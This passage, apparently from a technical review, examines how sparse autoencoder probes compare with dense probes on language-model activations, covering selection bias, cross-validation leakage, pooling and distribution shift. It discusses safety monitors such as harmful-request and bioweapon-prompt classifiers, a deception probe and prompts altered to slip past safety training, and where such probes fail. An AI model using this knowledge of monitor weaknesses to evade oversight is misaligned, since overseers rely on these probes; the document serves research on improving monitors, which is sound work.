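Keeping more latents makes the problem worse. In the same model, the 16 largest gaps average about 3.6 standard errors. If a probe adds up k independent latents, each with the sign of its own gap, the total gap grows in proportion to k but the standard deviation grows only with √k, so the combined gap, measured in standard deviations, is √k times the average one. With 512 examples per class, the top 16 useless latents reach a training AUC of 0.74 and the top 128 reach 0.93. Picking the latents in advance and using the labels only to set the signs would give 0.56 and 0.66, so the rest of the apparent performance comes from selection.

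Dense probes can overfit at least as much as SAE probes. A dense probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labeling of 20 examples, so its training AUC is 1.0, compared with 0.90 for the best useless latent. Finding out which probe suits a given task better therefore requires held-out data.

### What changes with real latents

Real latents are sparse, so the search effectively covers far fewer of them. At an L0 of 50, the last tokens of 20 passages produce about 1,000 active values. Well over 60,000 of the roughly 65,000 latents in the Qwen3-8B dictionary are therefore zero on every example, so their gap is exactly zero. Pooling over tokens brings many of them back into the search, because a 200-token passage can activate up to 10,000 different latents.

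Sparsity also changes how useless latents match the labels by chance. If a useless latent is active on 3 of the 20 examples, the chance that all three belong to the same class is about one in five. A dictionary with hundreds of such latents will therefore contain many that have perfect precision for one class on these examples. But a latent that is active on 3 of the 10 positives and no negatives has an AUC of only 0.65, so sparse latents are less likely to reach 0.90 by themselves than the normal model suggests. Several of them can still cover different positives, so a probe with 16 latents may again fit all 20 examples.

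Real latents also differ in scale, and those with the most variable values tend to have the largest mean differences by chance.

Correlation between latents reduces the number of distinct candidates, but this has only a modest effect on a single-latent probe. If every latent had 15 exact copies, only 1,024 would be distinct, and the largest gap would fall from 4.1 to about 3.4 standard errors. With 10 examples per class, the best training AUC would still be 0.86. The copies would affect larger probes much more, because the top 16 latents would all be copies of one another and combining them would do no better than using one. The figures of 0.74 and 0.93 above are therefore probably too high for a real dictionary.

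*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes the related argument that the size of a dictionary can by itself inflate sparse-probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. This can happen in two ways. A latent may happen to match the labels of the training examples, and the match then disappears on new examples. Or a random direction may partly align with something the model represents, and the latent then keeps working on new examples. The scores come from SAEBench, which uses thousands of training examples and separate test data, so accidental matches with the training labels could hardly explain them. Partial alignment with something the model represents is the more likely reason that random dictionaries do well there.

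### Ranking on the wrong examples

Choosing latents with training labels is ordinary supervised learning. Like fitting weights, it makes the training score too optimistic, but the score on unused test examples remains fair. Leakage occurs when the test examples are also used to rank the latents.

Gene-expression researchers ran into this problem two decades before SAE probes existed. They had measurements of thousands of genes from a few dozen tissue samples and wanted to diagnose cancer from a handful of genes. Several published classifiers seemed to make almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection Bias in Gene Extraction on the Basis of Microarray Gene-Expression Data*, found that researchers had often chosen the genes using all the samples before cross-validating the classifier, and traced the low error rates to this. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalyzed two published datasets,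 on colon cancer and leukemia, and chose the genes again each time they left samples out. The error for small sets of genes was no longer zero.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) gives an example with 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 random predictors unrelated to the labels, so no classifier can have a true error rate below 50%. The example selects the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbor, and the average error estimate is 3%.

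The same thing would happen with SAE latents. Suppose someone labels 20 passages by flipping a coin, ranks 16,384 latents on all 20, and cross-validates a probe on the top one. In the normal model, that latent's means for the two labels differ by 1.8 standard deviations on these passages, including the ones each fold leaves out. The cross-validated AUC would be about 0.9, even though the labels are random.

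To avoid this, the ranking has to be part of what each fold repeats:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. Rank the latents using only the remaining folds, and keep the top k.
3. Fit the probe on those k latents and the same examples.
4. Score it on the fold from step 1, then start again with the next one.

The selected latents may differ between folds, which is fine because the average score reflects the whole procedure, including how unstable its choices are. To build the final probe, one would rank the latents and fit the probe again on all the training data.

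Steps that don't use labels can come before the split. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, for example, accept filtering predictors by their variance, since this gives no predictor an unfair advantage. For an SAE probe, these steps include encoding every passage once, pooling the values by a fixed rule and dropping latents that are never active.

A simple check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the entire procedure, including the ranking. The average AUC over many shuffles should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.9, information about the held-out labels is getting into the probe.

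Even when a probe passes this check, its latents were still chosen using the labels. Karvonen and colleagues' description of an SAE as "not explicitly supervised" to isolate a concept therefore applies to the dictionary but not to the latent that the ranking picked.

### Choices that hide supervision

Ranking the latents is usually the largest search in the procedure, but researchers also choose a layer, an SAE, a value of k, a pooling rule and a penalty. Any choice they make using labeled examples is a form of training.

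In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues choose among 60 combinations of three SAEs, two values of k and ten penalty strengths. This choice takes about 6 bits, far fewer than choosing the latents, but it relies on a validation set much smaller than the training set. When they have 1,024 examples, they keep about 205 for validation. The validation AUC of a probe no better than chance then has a standard error of about 0.04, and the best of 60 independent probes of this kind would reach roughly 0.59. Their 60 settings produce similar probes, so the actual inflation in validation AUC should be smaller. Evaluating the chosen probe on a separate test set removes this inflation from the final result.

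Choosing by test score leaves any gain from chance in the reported result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same study's lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describes an example. SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they reported whichever method had the highest test AUC. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

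Some uses of test scores do less damage than this. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge slight leakage in their choice of SAEs and k. Even if they had compared a thousand combinations, the choice would amount to about 10 bits, spread over 113 test sets averaging 1,945 examples each. The same 10 bits could matter a great deal on a single test set of 100 examples.

The comparison of ranking rules in the previous section may have a similar problem, because it reports scores for the best layer of each model, and the Pythia models have between 6 and 32 layers. If the best layer was chosen using the same held-out scores, the reported scores are all slightly too high, though this should affect every rule about equally.

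Cutoffs are another example. Picking the cutoff that gives a one-latent probe its highest accuracy on the test set inflates that accuracy, because the choice uses the test labels. Reporting AUC avoids this, but the threshold for binarizing latents affects AUC, so it should also come from the training or validation data.

With very few examples, validation data may not show which probe is best. If the validation set has one positive and one negative example, the AUC can only be 0, ½ or 1. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most methods had a perfect validation AUC at the smallest training sizes. They broke ties in favor of SAE probes, then the narrowest SAE, then the largest k. In those cases, the choice of probe depended mostly on this preset rule rather than on the labels.

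Nested cross-validation tunes a probe and estimates its performance on the same small dataset. An outer loop sets aside one fold at a time for scoring. Within the remaining data, an inner loop runs the four steps above for every combination of settings and picks the best. The latents are then ranked again on all the data outside the outer fold, and the resulting probe is scored once on that fold. With five folds in each loop and three SAEs, this takes 80 rankings, because the same ranking works for every k and every penalty. Gurnee and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds for a mean-difference selection on neurons, so computing time is seldom a good reason to skip nested cross-validation.

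Choosing among SAEs can widen the search. According to *Beyond SAEs*, SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn substantially different dictionaries. Someone who trains five SAEs and reports the one with the best probe has in effect searched all five dictionaries. The top latent for a concept in that SAE may have no close match in the other four.

Labels used for tuning should count toward the number of labels a method needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim could fairly describe their probes as trained on a single positive example because they had fixed all settings beforehand. If they had tuned each probe on 1,000 further labeled examples, its test AUC might still have been accurate, but the claim about how few labels it needed would have been wrong.

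### What SAE probing studies report

Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by mean difference on the training prompts, so their test prompts play no part in choosing latents for a given probe. For training sets of 4 to 128 examples they use cross-validation, but they do not say whether they rank the latents again in each fold or only once on the full training set. If they ranked only once, the validation scores of their SAE probes were too high, which could have led them to choose too weak a penalty. The test scores would still be fair, and the mistake would be more likely to lower them than to raise them, so it could not explain a good test result.

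The documentation for their code package, PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark*, covers settings for k, penalty type and class balance, but not which examples the ranking uses.

Karvonen and colleagues specify the split between selection and evaluation data only for measuring absorption, where they look for first-letter latents on the training set and examine them on the test set. For their main sparse-probing tasks, they say they score the probes on 1,000 held-out examples, but not which examples they use to rank the latents. They also tried mean and maximum pooling and kept the mean because its accuracy was slightly higher, but they don't say which data they used for the comparison.

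With this much data, neither omission matters much. If the ranking had used all 5,000 examples, the best of 16,384 useless latents would have a test AUC of about 0.53 instead of 0.50. If a concept has a good latent of its own, the ranking would probably find it with or without the test examples. Choosing between only two pooling rules leaves little room to fit noise.

Leakage is a more serious concern in small projects. *Making Linear Probes Interpretable* describes a method that keeps the 2,000 latents with the highest F-statistics, then fits a regression with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties, using five-fold cross-validation to choose the mixture. Because the filter runs first, it may well have used the examples that each fold later holds out, as in the gene-expression studies. Cross-validation would then favor penalties that are too weak, and the finished probe would keep more useless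 latents. In the post's example, one latent responds to fortune cookies and has a weight of −0.016, and the post leaves open whether it is relevant. One way to check would be to repeat the whole selection on new labeled examples.

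## Comparing with a dense probe on equal terms

Good held-out results can show that an SAE probe works, but not that a dense probe would have done worse. Researchers have disagreed about this comparison since 2024. They have often given the two probes different tokens, amounts of tuning or training data, and the apparent advantage of SAE probes has tended to shrink when the conditions became more equal.

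### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

One of the first favorable reports came from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used the middle layer of two models, one with 18 layers and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic datasets and one written by people. As input, they tried both the last token alone and max-pooling, which takes the highest value that each latent or raw coordinate reaches anywhere in the prompt.

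On the synthetic prompts, max-pooled latents roughly matched, or perhaps slightly beat, raw activations in the smaller model, and they did best in Sonnet. On the human-written prompts, last-token probes beat max-pooled ones in the smaller model, and raw activations slightly beat latents in Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the max-pooled probes overfit the synthetic data. Max-pooling gives a probe about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and therefore many more chances to match an accidental pattern.

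The SAE also had an advantage in training data. The researchers oversampled synthetic biology text when they trained it, which improved the SAE probe on every dataset except the human-written one. The dense probe could not use this extra text. This advantage is fair, since learning from unlabeled text is the point of an SAE, but a general-purpose SAE probably won't give the same result.

The latents also seem to have lost some useful information. When last-token latents did worse than raw activations in Sonnet, the researchers trained another probe on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding this probe's predictions to the SAE probe's inputs closed the gap. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the latents. This may be because the L1 penalty makes active latents too small, which leaves part of each one's contribution in the residual.

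Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting. They called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

### Why taking the maximum favors latents

Max-pooling suits latents much better than raw coordinates, so a comparison that max-pools both favors the latents. A latent is zero when its pattern is absent and positive when it is present, so its maximum measures how strongly the pattern appears anywhere in the text. A raw coordinate usually mixes many features, so its maximum doesn't measure the strength of any one of them.

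Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and a concept's strength is x₁ − x₂. A positive passage has two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and a negative passage has two tokens with activations (3, 3) and (1, 1). The concept's strength is 2 and −2 on the positive passage's tokens, and 0 on both tokens of the negative passage. A latent that computes x₁ − x₂ and replaces negative values with zero therefore has a maximum of 2 in the positive passage and 0 in the negative passage. But taking the maximum of each raw coordinate gives (3, 3) for both passages, so no classifier could tell them apart from these maxima.

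Taking the weighted sum on each token and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the activations first, so the mean does not depend on the choice of coordinates in this way. But averaging dilutes a concept that appears on one token of a 200-token passage to 1/200 of its strength. The mean also fails in the example, because 2 and −2 cancel.

Attention pooling is a better option for a dense probe, because it learns from the labels which tokens to use:

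score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation on token t. The vector q determines each token's weight, and v determines what the probe reads from it. With q = v = (1, −1), the token (3, 1) receives 98% of the weight in the positive passage, and the passage scores 1.93. The negative passage scores 0. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of probe but did not test it.

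In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, max-pooling raw coordinates worked better than using the last token for synthetic prompts. But Tillman and Mossing found that it lowered the performance of dense probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues also found that it worked poorly.

Similarly, decision trees depend on the choice of coordinates because each branch tests a single input. Bricken and colleagues found that trees worked better on latents than on raw activations. But logistic regression did better than the trees, so this advantage matters mainly to someone who wants a classifier that is easy to read.

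### Adding SAE probes to a set of baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to a set of good methods for training probes on raw activations improves the results. They call this test the "quiver of arrows", where each probing method is an arrow.

The quiver starts with five methods that use the raw activation of the last token:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
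- nearest neighbors, which classifies an example by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

The researchers tried ten settings for each method. They then added six SAE probes, also with ten settings each. Each SAE probe used the top 16 or 128 latents by mean difference from an SAE with a width of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The 113 tasks ranged from easy to very hard and included predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball.

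For any set of methods M, let m*(M) be the method with the highest validation AUC. If B is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes, the benefit of having SAE probes is

Δ = AUC_test(m*(B ∪ S)) − AUC_test(m*(B))

Suppose the best baseline has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.90, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.88. Someone choosing between them by validation AUC would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02 in test AUC. If the SAE probe's validation AUC had been 0.90, they would have picked the baseline, and Δ would be zero whatever the SAE probe's test AUC.

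In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This average change was bound to be small, because the test AUC stayed the same on the other 99 tasks. The number of SAE wins is more informative. If all eleven probes had been equally good, one of the six SAE probes would have come first on about 62 tasks.

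Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the quiver can put SAE probes at a disadvantage. If it includes several SAE probes, one may score well on the validation data by luck and then score worse on the test data. They therefore also compared average test AUC without choosing a method for each dataset, and SAE probes still did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

They had expected this result in standard conditions, where a dense probe has enough balanced data to find a good direction by itself.

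A replication on Llama-3.1-8B also found no overall advantage for SAE probes, although they did noticeably better on a few tasks. It used only one SAE, with an L0 of 55. Probes on Gemma improved with higher L0, so a denser SAE might have done somewhat better. The researchers also compared eight types of SAE, released between 2023 and 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

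### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabeled data

Other tests made it harder to train a dense probe. To make data scarce, the researchers used 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. To make the classes imbalanced, they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in both the training and test sets. On average across datasets, adding SAE probes to the quiver did not meaningfully improve performance at any training set size or level of imbalance.

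SAE probes had many chances to help. On the smallest training sets, validation AUCs were often tied and ties went to the SAE probe, so the quiver selected SAE probes on many datasets. This made the test close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and the baseline that looked best in validation. The quiver also selected SAE probes more often when the classes were very unbalanced.

Label noise required a different design, because wrong labels make it hard to choose a method. If the classes are balanced and a share ρ of the validation labels is flipped at random, the expected validation AUC becomes

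½ + (1 − 2ρ)(AUC − ½)

Flipping 30% of labels shrinks a 0.05 difference in validation AUC between two probes to 0.02. Each validation AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the better probe could easily score lower. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two fixed methods, logistic regression on raw activations and a probe on 128 latents from the narrowest SAE. They flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on clean ones. The SAE probe scored higher on many individual datasets but was no better on average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

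An earlier post from the same project, originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", reported much more favorable results. Subhash and Josh used more than 60 datasets and an SAE with a million latents, of which they kept 100. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons across all training sizes, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise they beat it on more than 60%.

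SAE probes both won and lost by the largest margins on small training sets, so a win rate of 35% did not mean that they were a good choice there. The post also found that SAE probes tended to do better relative to the baselines on tasks that a single latent could perform well. If no latent matched the concept, the loss of information could outweigh any benefit from having fewer inputs.

Subhash and Josh later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative" and that SAE probes were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. Some of the SAE probes' wins on noisy data disappeared when they chose methods by validation AUC. They also found that baselines could detect the dataset errors that had seemed to require an SAE. It is harder to trace their changed conclusion on label noise to one cause, because the later test used more datasets but also a much narrower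 SAE and an L1 penalty instead of L2.

### Pooling across tokens

Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token, so they repeated the comparison with pooling to see whether pooling explained Anthropic's more favorable result. They took each latent's maximum over the whole text and kept 128 latents. For comparison, they trained attention-pooled probes on raw activations. They describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but their results table lists 46, and their reported percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 46.

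| SAE probe uses | Dense probe uses | SAE win rate | Wins out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% | 1 |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% | 9 |
| Either, chosen by validation AUC | Last token or attention pooling, chosen by validation AUC | 8.7% | 4 |

The SAE probe's wins rose from one to nine when it was given more tokens while the dense probe still had only the last token. They fell to four when the dense probe could use every token as well. This is good evidence that the last-token baseline had exaggerated the value of the SAE. The size of the effect is less certain, because the drop from nine to four is only five datasets and the last comparison changed two things at once, adding attention pooling and choosing between the options by validation AUC.

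The last row is not perfectly matched either, because the dense probe could learn which tokens to weight, while the SAE probe always took each latent's maximum across tokens. For Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, attention pooling adds another 3,584 weights to train. An SAE probe with learned attention might recover some of the lost wins.

Attention pooling can make a probe much more accurate. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. The attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe trained with the same hyperparameters. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, no better than chance, so the extra flexibility alone did not explain the result. An SAE probe with 60% accuracy would easily beat the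 linear probe while being much less accurate than the attention probe.

But attention pooling isn't always the strongest baseline. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares it with mean pooling on data for detecting unsafe responses, after converting the activations to a format that different models can share. On unbalanced data, attention pooling was consistently worse, with large gaps in AUC, probably because the probe has to learn which tokens matter from only a few positive examples. With ordinary activations from a single model, attention and mean pooling performed similarly. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that attention probes had lower AUC when trained on a few positives and many negatives.

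The best pooling rule for latents also varies. Max-pooling was crucial in Bricken and colleagues' experiments and in Tillman and Mossing's, but mean-pooling worked slightly better on 35 tasks in *AbsTopK* (2025). A comparison that tries only one pooling rule for the latents and one for the dense probe can therefore favor either by accident.

### Which side the design favored

Several choices in the 113-dataset study helped SAE probes. The study chose SAEs and k by test AUC, which leaked a little test information and could benefit only these probes. SAE probes also had 60 combinations of settings, compared with 50 for the five baselines together, and they won ties.

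The baselines also had an advantage because the quiver included five kinds of classifier for raw activations but only logistic regression for latents. This advantage was probably small, since logistic regression was most often the best method on raw activations as well.

The choice of layer is a more serious concern. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. Critics objected that a model might represent some concept with a few clean features at another layer. At layer 20, a dense probe could still combine thousands of coordinates weakly related to the concept, but a probe limited to a few latents could not. The critics proposed expanding the quiver so that every method could use several layers. The researchers accepted that using one layer could favor dense probes somewhat, but did not expect a big difference.

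Some evidence supports that reply. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared SAE features from layers 9, 20 and 31 of the same model and found that the middle layer usually did slightly better. So layer 20 seems a reasonable choice for SAE probes too, on average. But the objection is about individual tasks, and some of them could still have done much better at another layer.

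### Other favorable results

Gallifant and colleagues reached a positive conclusion about SAEs after testing them with three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Their main method had no selection step. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted a logistic regression on the entire dictionary. On toxic text in several languages, this gave F1 scores of about 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a dense probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for SAE probes that used only the latents with the largest mean differences.

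The dense probe used only the last token, so the comparison has the same weakness as the second row of the table above. The full dictionary's advantage over selected latents is also uncertain, because it appeared in peak performance, while the selected latents had a higher mean F1 across languages, layers and models.

Kantamneni and colleagues got a less favorable result for binarized latents, but they took the maximum over tokens where Gallifant and colleagues took the sum, so their result is not an exact test of this method. A latent with a value of 0.3 on each of four tokens has a sum of 1.2, which is binarized to 1, and a maximum of 0.3, which is binarized to 0. The sum also lets longer texts switch on more latents, which could help if the two classes differ in length. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, both studies examined pooling, so whether a study examined it cannot explain why they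 disagree.

Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, also found that max-pooled SAE probes generally beat dense probes on the last token. They tested the probes on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive movie reviews. The exception was movie reviews with little training data, where max-pooling seems to have added noise because most of the information about sentiment was already on the last token.

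Their SAE had no special training on text related to the tasks, so it lacked one of the advantages that the SAE had in Anthropic's experiments. They also tuned the penalty separately for each kind of probe. Their dense baselines used the last token, max-pooled coordinates and a mean of normalized activations, and the last token worked best. They recommend SAE probes over dense ones when extra computation at inference time is unavailable, but they did not test attention pooling, so their dense baseline may be too weak to support that recommendation.

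They also tried to improve the dense probe with a method they call prompted probing. They add a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, run the model on the longer text, and train a dense probe on the last token. The question should lead the model to gather the relevant information at that token. This method needed the fewest labeled examples overall, and with plenty of data it was about as good as the max-pooled SAE probe. Combining it with SAE latents didn't improve results substantially.

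Tillman and Mossing suggest that prompting and max-pooling do something similar, since both gather information spread over many tokens. If they are right, much of the SAE probe's advantage came from gathering this information, which attention pooling can do without an SAE. Prompted probing, however, requires running the model again on additional tokens, while an ordinary probe can reuse activations the model has already computed.

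### Closer matches

Tyagi and Heimersheim came closer to matching the inputs. They trained linear probes and SAE probes with the same four pooling rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum with softmax weights. They also included attention probes and a simpler method based on cosine similarity, making 13 probes in all. Because they wanted to know whether extra negative examples help, their main results are averages over the five probes with the highest AUC, which can't show whether latents are better than raw activations.

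Using the same settings for both kinds of probe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Tillman and Mossing used C = 1 for both in their main results, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, but found that the best value was 0.1 for latents and 0.001 for raw activations. The best values will differ between models, but a single value can easily be close to ideal for one input and make the penalty far too weak for the other.

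Each example in *SynthSAEBench* is a single artificial activation, so pooling is not an issue. Logistic regression on the activations detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best type of SAE. This fits the results on language models, but the conditions were close to ideal for a dense probe. The test covered only the 4,096 most common features, and the probe trained on about 1.6 million labeled activations, so the result is weak evidence of what happens with 20 labeled examples.

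SAE probes have no clear general advantage in these studies once the dense probe has access to the same tokens, but the results don't rule out an advantage on particular tasks. Some of the four remaining wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' study could come from an unusually good latent, although choosing among several probes on 46 datasets would probably produce a few wins by chance.

### A checklist for an equal comparison

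Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend varying one part of the method at a time while keeping the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort fixed. A fair comparison between an SAE probe and a dense probe would include these steps.

1. Give both probes the same text, cut off at the same length and with the same chat formatting. Bricken and colleagues found that performance suffered when the markers for user and assistant turns did not match those in the model's and the SAE's training data.
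2. Try several pooling rules for each side. The dense probe should have at least the last token, the mean and attention pooling. The SAE probe should have the last token, the mean and the maximum, and preferably learned attention too.
3. Tune the penalty separately for each input, over a wide range and with a similar number of attempts. If the dense probe can use other classifiers, such as a small neural network, let the SAE probe use them as well.
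4. Let each side choose its own layer with validation data. If this is too expensive, report results at the best layer for dense probes and the best layer for SAE probes.
5. Repeat the ranking of latents in every cross-validation fold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for both the ranking and the scaling of latents, and removes test texts that also appear in the training data.
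6. Choose the SAE, its L0 and k without using the final test data. Averaging over SAEs trained with different random seeds, as the same paper does with five, avoids reporting a lucky dictionary.
7. State how many labels each method used, including those for validation, and whether the SAE's training text was related to the task. An SAE trained on extra biology text should not stand in for a general-purpose one.
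8. Add a probe on randomly chosen active latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses 20 of them, which gives a rough idea of how much a probe can achieve without choosing latents by their relation to the labels.
9. Score every probe on the same test examples and report the size of the differences with their uncertainty, as well as the number of wins. On an easy dataset, a win can mean an AUC of 0.999 against 0.998.

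## Testing on data unlike the training set

The comparisons so far mostly used test examples from the same source as the training examples. In practice, a probe's inputs often differ from its training data. Users write in other languages, real documents look unlike synthetic ones, and people who want to misuse a model change their wording to avoid detection. Researchers call such a systematic difference a distribution shift, and many expected SAE probes to be especially useful when one occurs.

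### Why a few latents might transfer better

Smith and colleagues distinguish between noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds in new examples from the same source, but not elsewhere. True signal holds everywhere. With thousands of training examples, both SAE and dense probes can avoid most of the noise, so their performance on data unlike the training set depends on how much they rely on spurious correlations.

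Suppose the French training passages come from parliamentary debates and the English ones from novels. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so besides detecting French it can give a little weight to political vocabulary, formality and sentence length. A probe on a few latents can't combine many small contributions like these. If the dictionary has a latent for French, selection should favor it over the latents for politics and formality, and the probe should still work on French novels.

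This argument assumes that the French latent outranks the latents for accidental cues. But the ranking uses only the training labels, and a spurious correlation predicts those labels by definition. Say the French latent is active on 75% of the French passages and none of the English ones, because other latents have absorbed the rest. A politics latent is active on 90% of the French passages and 10% of the English ones. If each latent has a constant value when active, the French latent has an AUC of 0.875 and the politics latent 0.90, so a probe restricted to one latent would depend entirely on the politics latent. On new passages where politics is equally common in both languages, that probe's AUC would fall to 0.5, while the French latent would still have an AUC of 0.875.

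*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared latents of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct on prompts that resemble tests and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Most of the latents ranked highest by mean difference corresponded to formatting artifacts.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the problem on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts by training on all but one and testing on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, a dense probe had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but only 0.912 on the left-out datasets, where an SAE probe had 0.838. The dense probe used a later layer, but dense probes did about equally well at both layers, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the gap between the two probes.

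Fomin also checked how much each latent's weight depended on any one dataset:

r = minᵢ w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w

Here w is the latent's weight in the full probe and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing from the training data. A value near 1 means the weight is stable. A value near zero or negative means the latent's usefulness depended on a particular dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the top latents were dataset shortcuts, depending on the model. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to know the label. Some of these latents may be harmless, since the measure takes the worst case over all datasets and a latent's weight can also shrink because weight shifts to a correlated latent.

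### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In a March 2025 study, Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful, regardless of whether the model complies. They took the training prompts from one public collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions, and used other sources for the shifted test set.

The researchers also altered some of the prompts. Some alterations disguised a harmful request or tried to get around the model's safety training, while others kept the alarming text but made the request harmless. The shifted set used alterations that did not appear in training. This gave 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 shifted examples.

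All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the maximum over tokens worked only slightly better than using the token that ends the user's turn, so pooling mattered much less here than in Anthropic's experiments. Choosing latents by mean differences or by L1 weights gave similar results.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training set and was nearly perfect on new examples from the same source, but it did clearly worse on the shifted data. The researchers had predicted that the dense probe would be the one to fit the training data well and transfer badly.

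The SAE may have been a poor match for the task, because its training data consisted of the chat model's activations on general text formatted as user prompts and included none of the model's own conversations. Finetuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training a new SAE entirely on chat data was no better than finetuning, and adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference. The choice of training text therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

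This test could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, because the dense probe's AUC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. The dense probe had also benefited indirectly from the SAE, because the researchers had used latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts and removed those differences from the data. Without this cleaning, the dense probe might have learned the formatting differences and transferred less well. But neither point explains why the SAE probes did worse on the cleaned data.

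### What the SAE discards

To test whether the SAE itself was losing information, Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on its reconstructions. These probes required no ranking of latents and had no limit on the number of inputs. The table shows how much worse they performed than probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | New data, same source | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
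| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, the original SAE increased the share of wrongly ordered pairs in the shifted data from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. On data from the training source, the drop in performance was negligible.

An activation x is the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and a residual r, so for any probe weights w,

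w·x = w·x̂ + w·r

A probe on x̂ cannot use the second term. This barely hurts performance on the training data, because x̂ still contains enough patterns that predict the labels. Some of those patterns stop working under the shift, and some of the information that would still predict the labels seems to be in r. An SAE is trained to reproduce as much of the activation as it can with few latents, so it can drop a direction that contributes little to the activation but matters a lot for one task. Tests on data like the training set can easily miss this loss.

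The result doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a probe on x̂ might have learned a direction that transfers badly even though a better one was available. Training a probe on the reconstructions of labeled examples from the shifted data would help distinguish these explanations. If that probe still did worse than one on the original activations, the reconstruction would probably be missing some of the information.

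The latents may also retain more than the reconstruction does. A weighted sum of the coordinates of x̂ is also a weighted sum of latents, because

w·x̂ = (W_decᵀw)·z + w·b_dec

A linear probe on the whole dictionary can therefore compute any function that a linear probe on x̂ can, and sometimes more. A probe on 20 latents is much more restricted.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the output of a published deception probe for Qwen3-8B in the same way. The SAE reconstruction contributed 26% of the probe's margin, roughly how strongly it separates the classes, and the residual contributed 74%. Removing the latents most closely aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructions but almost none on the original activations. Someone who read only the latents would therefore have missed most of what this probe used. A probe trained on reconstructions might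 lose less, since this one was trained on original activations.

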